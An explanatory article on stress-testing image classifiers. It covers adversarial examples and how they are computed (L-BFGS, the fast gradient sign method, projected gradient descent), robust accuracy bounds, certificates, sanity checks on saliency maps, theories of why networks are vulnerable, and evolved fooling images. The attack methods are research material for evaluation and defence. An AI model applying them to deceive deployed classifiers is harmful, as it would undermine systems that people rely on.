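# Testing AI systems for hidden failures: adversarial examples, fooling images and sanity checks on explanations

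## What a stress test measures that a test set does not

A stress test of an AI system is a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make it fail. More often, people run the system on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that were not used in its training, and report the share it gets right. Stress tests of learned systems go back at least to January 2004, when John Graham-Cumming showed a conference on spam how one learning filter could work out which extra words would get a message past another. About ten years later, researchers found that changes to a photograph too slight for people to notice could change a neural network's answer. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers have since also tested the tools that people use to explain networks, because some of those tools produce convincing output that depends very little on the network.

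Most of these methods grew up on image classifiers, so it helps to know how one works.

### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (a colour image has three numbers per pixel). It puts out one raw score for each class it knows. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. Logits can be any size, so a final step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

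$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network answers "cat" with 87% confidence. Confidence is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen class, and the arithmetic doesn't ensure that it matches how often the network is right. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and its confidence was on average 4.7 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

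Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.14 if the picture above shows a cat and 2.14 if it shows a dog. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and uses it to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

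The same calculus works on the pixels with the weights held fixed. The gradient of the loss (or of a single logit) with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss or logit would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. Attackers follow this input gradient to increase the loss. Some explanation tools display it as a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the output.

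A toy classifier with three grey pixels and two classes makes this concrete. Let its cat logit minus its dog logit be

$$m(x) = x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.6$$

The gradient of *m* is (1, −2, 2) at every input. For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), *m* = 0.1, so the answer is "cat" by a narrow margin.

### Averages and worst cases

Accuracy on a random test set estimates an average, which is the chance that the classifier will be right about the next image from the same source. That average is the right measure for many purposes, but rare failures barely affect it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so random testing can barely distinguish this system from a perfect one. An adversary searching for the failure might find it.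 This is a reason to run adversarial tests even where an attack is unlikely, because if a strong adversary cannot make the system misbehave on purpose, the system probably won't misbehave by chance.

The toy classifier shows the gap on a small scale. Each of its three pixels can be shifted up or down by 0.03, which gives eight combinations. Only one changes the answer. It moves the first pixel down, the second up and the third down, taking *m* from 0.1 to −0.05. Random shifts of this size therefore fail to fool the classifier seven times out of eight. The gradient gives the harmful shift directly, because it shows which way to move each pixel to lower *m*. A real image has thousands of pixels and far more possible combinations of shifts. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, accordingly describe adversarial changes as relatively easy to compute but rare by chance unless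 they are large.

A worst-case test has to limit what the attacker may change, because an attacker who may repaint the whole image can simply replace it with a picture of a dog. These limits are part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which might be any wrong answer or a particular one (a targeted attack). They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

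The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box attacks, made with access to the model's weights, and black-box attacks, made without it. A black-box attacker may see the full list of probabilities or only the winning label, and may have thousands of queries or very few. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how any defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box access gives the most accurate measure of robustness because it allows the strongest attacks. White-box testing is a less good guide to what an outsider could currently do to a product whose weights are secret.

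### How big is a small change?

Testers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns all the pixel changes into one number. Work on images mostly uses two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

If a three-pixel image is changed by (0.02, −0.01, 0.02), the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.02 and the L2 norm is √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03. If only the first pixel is changed, by 0.03, the L2 norm is still 0.03, but the L-infinity norm rises to 0.03. A limit on the L-infinity norm allows an attacker to make a faint change to every pixel at once, while under a limit on the L2 norm, a bigger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

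The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that a test allows under its chosen norm. Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers choose such budgets so that the true label should stay the same for every image within them.

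The same ε means different things under different norms. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the toy classifier fails, as above. With an L2 budget of 0.03, the most damaging change is (−0.01, 0.02, −0.02), which lowers *m* by 0.09 to 0.01, so the classifier still outputs "cat". We therefore can't say whether it passed until we name the norm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a similar example beyond pixel changes. The success rates of a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that disrupts a task measure different risks, so it is a mistake to compare them directly.

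Real attackers need not keep their changes small. Someone trying to get malicious software past a detector cares whether the program still runs, not how many bytes changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets, which cap the size of a change, are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They argue that a system that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, even though a system that withstands the tiny changes may not withstand realistic ones. Tests with norm budgets therefore seem a reasonable way to measure weakness, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

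### Robust accuracy, from above and below

Robust accuracy puts the worst case into a formula. For *N* test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier *f* and a budget ε,

$$RA(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right about the altered image and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is taken over all allowed changes δ, so a single change that fools the classifier brings an image's score to 0. The formula then averages these worst-case scores over the images. With a budget of zero, it gives ordinary accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies the same construction to the loss, replacing the average loss with the average of the largest loss that an allowed change can cause on each image.

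One line of arithmetic gives the minimum for the toy classifier, but calculating it is infeasible for real networks. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays feasible as the problem grows. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change. A published robust accuracy is therefore nearly always the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the worst allowed change that an attack finds.

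An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack finds harmful changes for 500 of those. Anyone can check the 500 altered images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. The other 400 images may have no harmful change, or the search may have missed one because it took steps of the wrong size or stopped too early. If a better attack then breaks 60 more, the bound drops to 34%, though the classifier hasn't changed.

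The bound can be loose. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on the same classifier of handwritten digits produced upper bounds more than 22 percentage points apart. Goodfellow and Papernot describe the general problem in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*: a tester who finds *n* bad inputs knows that there are at least *n*, but security requires knowing that there are at most *n*.

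A bound from the other side requires a proof. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input. One way to get it uses the Lipschitz constant *L* of the network, a cap on how far the logits can move for each unit of change in the input. If the input moves by at most ε in L2, the list of logits moves by at most *L*ε. The worst way to spend that movement is to push the top logit down and the runner-up up by equal amounts, which narrows the gap between them by √2·*L*ε. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

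$$R = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With the logits from before, 4 for cat and 2 for dog, and a network with *L* = 4, the radius is 2/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.35. Computing this kind of certificate takes one run of the network, but finding a small enough *L* is difficult. For a network trained in the usual way, the easy estimate is the product of all the layers' constants. Brau and colleagues point out that this is typically far too large, which makes the guaranteed radius very small. Useful certificates mostly come from networks designed for the purpose.

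The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. An image that survived an attack may still be vulnerable. A certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

The true robust accuracy lies between the two bounds, and each bound is a check on the other. If an attack breaks a certified image, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes this comparison, and the accuracy under attack was above the certified accuracy at every budget, as it has to be.

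Sometimes an attack is enough to show that a network isn't robust, without any certificate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Chiron and colleagues classified 92.95% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.28% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. It therefore has essentially no robustness at that budget. A second network, which they built with *L* capped at 4, got 78.17% on unaltered images and 51.80% under the same attack, and had certificates for 62.12%. The lower bound from the certificates can exceed the upper bound from the attack because the certificates were for a smaller budget of 36/255, about 0.14.

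### Does the explanation depend on the model?

All of this relies on knowing the right answer. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so a tester can mark the classifier wrong if it gives another label. A tester can't check a saliency map that highlights the cat's ears in the same way, because nobody has a list of the pixels the network actually used.

An easier question is whether the tool responds to the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this by adapting the randomisation test from statistics. They run the tool on the real model and on a version with something essential made random, then compare the outputs. In the toy classifier, the input gradient equals the weights, (1, −2, 2), so new random weights give a new explanation. A tool that only traced the outlines in a picture would give the same output for both models.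 The training labels can also be randomised. Adebayo and colleagues imagine training a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations match those of a model trained on the real diagnoses, they do not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

The randomised model is a random baseline that serves as a control, like the control group in an experiment. In a well-known example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Everyone knew in advance that there was nothing to find, but a standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

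*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to BERT, an early language model. The experiment used probes, small classifiers that try to read some property off a network's internal activity, in this case whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. The experimenters then replaced BERT's weights with random ones, 100 times over, and trained probes on those networks as well. Not one layer of the real BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. To decide this they counted how many of the *B* random networks scored at least as well as the trained one:

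$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}$$

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. The smallest possible *p* is 1/101 with 100 random networks, just under 0.01, and 1/21 with 20, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

A probe can still pick up a good deal about sentiment from a random network because the words are the network's input, and random layers scramble them without destroying them. BERT may still contain this information, but the probe's success is no evidence that training put it there. The comparison with guessing would naturally have led a reader to credit the training.

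The choice of baseline matters as much as having one. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve equations from physics, compares each trained network with untrained ones of the same shape and with networks trained on different equations. Shuffling a physical quantity across the grid points would have been a simpler control, but it was useless because shuffling destroys smoothness, and every quantity in the study was smooth enough to beat its shuffled version easily.

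*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls even a well-chosen random baseline "a low bar". A tool that passes shows that its output depends on the model's training, but it may still point to the wrong part of the picture. Failing is a serious problem, at least for any task that depends on what the model learned.

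## Small image changes that reverse a classifier's answer

The study that set off most later work on adversarial examples treats them as solutions to an optimisation problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image *x* with *m* pixel values, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the change *r* that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

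Here *f* is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the legal range of brightness. A solution is the smallest change, in L2, that makes the classifier answer *l*. Searching for it directly is hard, because the label either flips or stays and gives no sign that the search is getting closer. They therefore used the loss for label *l*, which falls smoothly as the network's probability for *l* rises, and minimised

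$$c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

The constant *c* sets how heavily the search penalises the size of the change. The researchers tried different values of *c* to find a small change that still produced the chosen label. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, uses gradients and a running estimate of how the loss curves. A deep network's loss has many dips, so the search may miss the smallest change, which it would find exactly if the loss were bowl-shaped. The published sizes are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed.

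They ran the search on several small classifiers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. They also tested AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and a network of about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images. For every image they tried, the search found a hard-to-see change that altered the answer. AlexNet labelled altered photographs of different kinds of things "ostrich". The root mean square of the pixel changes on AlexNet averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The MNIST networks needed larger changes, averaging between 0.058 and 0.14.

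Random noise did far less damage. With noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits (a standard deviation of 1), the classifier still got about half of them right.

### The same image fools a second network

Szegedy and colleagues also discovered transfer, which means that an input made to fool one model can also fool a different one. In their cleanest test, they split the MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half. They trained network C, which had the same shape as A, on the other half. The table gives each network's error rate on images altered to fool A.

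| Input | Network A | Network B (other shape) | Network C (other data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made against A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes barely transferred to C, which got about 2% of ordinary test digits wrong. The search had stopped as soon as A gave the wrong answer, so the changes were only just large enough to work on A. Enlarging them by about 60% made them work on a network trained on none of A's training data, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can build a substitute network and develop the attack on that. Researchers have since used this method against commercial systems.

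Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of inputs that are too improbable to turn up in a test set, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, as there is a rational number near every real number. This idea does not easily explain why an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another trained on different data, since both networks would need pockets in the same places. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later work also counted against the idea, because it found that adversarial examples fill whole regions instead of lying at isolated points.

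### Many tiny effects that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too regular, rather than too irregular as in the pockets explanation. Their explanation begins with a linear score, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a weight.

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers. If a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, every weight has size 0.01, and an attacker may change each number by 0.007, then one change can move the score by only 0.00007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.00007, or about 0.03.

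A rise of 10.5 in the gap between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 36,000. The total effect of pixel shifts that align with the weights grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of random shifts grows only with its square root. In both cases, the largest change to any single pixel stays at 0.007. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the same weights and shifts would move the score by just 0.055. So even a linear classifier, which has no depth, can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. How often an attack succeeds also depends on how far apart the scores were to begin with, and that distance can grow with the number of inputs too.

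The argument leads straight to an attack. Write *J* for the loss on the correct label and *g* for its gradient with respect to the input. For a small change η,

$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

With an L-infinity budget, each $\eta_i$ can be anything between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. Each term is therefore largest when $\eta_i$ is ε with the same sign as $g_i$, and the best change is

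$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights and *y* for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and it needs one gradient calculation where L-BFGS needs a long search. In the toy classifier of the previous section it gives the one harmful combination out of eight.

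The best-known example of the fast gradient sign method is a picture of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The step matched the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet's own rescaling of the pixels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the change as even smaller, too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. If so, an attacker would have to feed the pixel values to the network directly, which is a strong assumption about access.

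For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see such a change but can still read the digit, since each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink. A single-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.1, a maxout network got 87.15% wrong. The single-layer result is strong evidence that depth isn't the cause. The quirks of individual networks aren't the cause either, since a combination of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% wrong when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one of them.

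Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This fits the linear account, because such units do not keep responding more strongly as an input moves further in one direction. They are also poor at recognising a digit that looks different from the stored one, so people don't build large classifiers from them.

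According to the linear account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, so changing an image in a direction that fools one should fool the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a single-layer classifier and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network and the single-layer classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis function networks, the figure was 54.3%. The gap favours the linear account, but 54.3% is still far above chance, given nine wrong digits to choose from, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of the transfer.

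### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and that gradient may be a poor guide a short distance away. On ImageNet the fast gradient sign method produces error rates of about 63 to 69%, according to a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in their 2017 work on robust training, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

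$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that moves up five times in a row would end up 10/255 above its original value, so the projection brings it back to 8/255 above. Testers usually run the procedure several times and keep the worst result for each image. Using 100 steps, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.1% to 3.7% with a budget of 3/255, and to 0.7% with 8/255 (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*).

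If networks were linear, PGD would gain nothing over one full step, because the gradient would be the same everywhere. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption on networks that divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the line between them crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

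That seems right about the literal assumption, but the number of boundaries doesn't measure how sharply the output bends at each one. Many slight bends can leave a nearly straight line. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's logits along the attack direction, the lines were straight over long stretches, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. So the point about many small effects adding up still holds. The linear account can't explain why a network has learned weights that respond to such patterns.

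### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer: the patterns are useful. By a feature they mean any function that turns an image into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y·f(x)* is positive on average. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change:

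$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A faint texture that measures +0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs separates the two perfectly. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.03 can reverse its sign every time, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't push the classifier to use ears rather than the texture.

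To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They took a picture of a dog, for example, chose another class at random, such as cat, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They added the altered picture to the training set with the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

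The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% after normal training. Only the slight alterations linked pictures to labels in the new training set, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The new label depended on the old one by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "horse". A network that learned the visible shapes would call every real dog a horse and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively. The effect is real, but its size varies with the set-up.

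This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a set of apparently mislabelled pictures that had been altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from that network.

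More recent evidence comes from changing which features a network uses. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct the faces in a network's training data. They reversed the usual method for making networks robust, so that training favoured brittle features, and the rate of successful reconstruction fell from 84% to 6.5%. These networks were more accurate than networks with other privacy defences, but also more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Evidently, networks can rely heavily on brittle features to classify images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images, where such features look like noise to people.

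### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Gabriel Goh objected in 2019 that some visible information may leak into the altered pictures. If a picture of a dog becomes slightly cat-like in a way that survives further small changes, a network could learn from that. Goh measured this leakage and found that it explains a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. Leakage can't easily explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule experiment, where the visible shapes all indicate the wrong class.

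Preetum Nakkiran raised a more basic objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues built mislabelled training sets out of such examples, and the networks trained on them classified 11.3% and 7.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the same as guessing. These examples contain nothing useful about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have causes other than brittle features, and claim only that such features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

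How common are the useless ones? Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs and estimated their share. For each network under attack they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They then compared the four networks' average output on the original image and on the altered one. On their scale, 1 means that the outputs differ as much as they would for two real images from the two classes, and 0 means that the other networks noticed no difference. Counting scores below 0.1 as bugs, they found these shares among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network:

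| Budget | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Bugs can be exploited with smaller image changes than shared features can, and PGD exploits shared features once larger changes are allowed. At 8/255, the usual limit for this dataset, the account of Ilyas and colleagues explains nearly all the adversarial examples.

The result may be partly circular, because the scale comes close to defining a feature as whatever similar networks have in common. But another check by Crawford and colleagues supports it. When they flipped, cropped and rotated the altered images slightly, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. This suggests that examples built not to transfer rely on faults in one network, while ordinary PGD examples rely on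 patterns that several networks have learned.

Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that brittleness is a property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had made a "robust" training set by redrawing each picture to contain mainly what an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples) responds to. Ordinary training on the redrawn pictures then gave a fairly robust network. In the 2026 repetition, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy with a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks at that budget used shared features, so the new network had apparently found brittle patterns in pictures that were supposed to have none. The features a network learns depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on what is in them.

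According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Ang Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that non-robust features help only when a network learns from labels. That would make them shortcuts for one way of learning, and less like real properties of cats and dogs. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test images that robust networks classify better than standard ones do, which suggests that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attacker.

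### Too many features for the space

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that the weakness may come from how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 units has 512 dimensions, but the network may have to represent many more features than that. It can do so by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates all those that overlap with it.

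In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can make it large by raising many features slightly. Suppose a "gibbon" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising each of the 100 by 0.02 adds 0.002 apiece to the gibbon feature, or 0.2 in total. This is the same sum as in the linear argument, with features instead of pixels.

Elhage and colleagues had already shown such attacks working in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiments using networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. These networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Vulnerability to attack rose with the packing, except for one dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. The effect also ran the other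 way, since adversarial training reduced the packing.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or measure superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. Its error was lower for more robust networks, as expected if superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability. In the network's last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, but adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method activated hardly more than clean images. These results are consistent with superposition as a cause, but the evidence for real networks is indirect.

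Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. In small networks whose feature directions they knew, they calculated the most damaging change using only the overlaps between those directions. PGD found changes in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep all its classes apart, 1,000 attempts at each allowed size of change produced no adversarial example. The results also supported their account of transfer. When patterns in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

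Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network so that its ten classes shared two dimensions. The overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions, but attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Interference in earlier layers might explain some of the attacks that still succeeded, but the main tests covered only the last layer.

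Their account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues on what makes a feature brittle. If their account is right, the same texture could be brittle in one network but robust in another that stores it apart from other features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack in. Elimadi built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones and labelled the weak ones non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of the levels.

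The match is less impressive than it sounds. No weak feature exceeded 0.2, and the attack's budget works out to roughly 1, so the attack could overwhelm any weak feature. The network also had to reproduce its input rather than classify it. In a photograph, a brittle pattern may be spread over thousands of pixels, and nobody has yet shown that adversarial training removes such patterns from a real classifier in the same way.

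## Unrecognisable images that networks label with near certainty

The attacks in the previous section start with a picture of something, and people can still recognise it afterwards. A fooling image is unrecognisable to people, but a network assigns it to a class with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made thousands of them, some like television static and others like abstract wallpaper. They had hoped to produce recognisable images by searching for those that a network scored highest.

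### Breeding a picture for every class

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two networks: LeNet, which reads MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and a version of AlexNet whose first guess is wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps the versions that raise the network's confidence. Because the algorithm used only that confidence, this was a black-box attack.

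The algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores one champion image for each class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. At each step it copies a random champion, alters the copy and runs it through the network, which returns a confidence for every class. The copy replaces the champion of any class for which it scores higher than that champion. Suppose the starfish champion scores 40% for starfish and the baseball champion scores 12% for baseball. An altered copy of the starfish champion that scores 35% for starfish and 15% for baseball does not replace the starfish champion, but it becomes the new baseball champion.

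Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. One, the direct encoding, is a list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. The values start random, and each initially has a 10% chance of changing in every generation. That chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static.

The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes in a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution alters the CPPN's weights and wiring, so one mutation can change the whole picture. Its units compute functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value on both sides of its centre, so applying it to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetrical, while a sine of the vertical coordinate makes the picture repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to PicBreeder, a website where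 people choose which pictures will breed, had already used CPPNs to evolve recognisable objects, so the encoding could produce them. However, the search for confidence did not require the pictures to be recognisable.

A third method, gradient ascent, does need the network's weights. It starts with the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels until the network's confidence in a chosen class reaches 99.99%. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the pixels closer to the average picture, the images showed more recognisable features and confidence fell slightly, to a mean of 98.6%.

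### How confident the networks were

On MNIST, evolution with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. The patterned images reached the same confidence within a few generations.

The direct encoding was less successful on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so a confidence threshold would not have separated the patterned images from real ones.

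Many patterned images repeat one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. Removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the network responds more to local details than to an object's overall structure, since few real remote controls have so many buttons.

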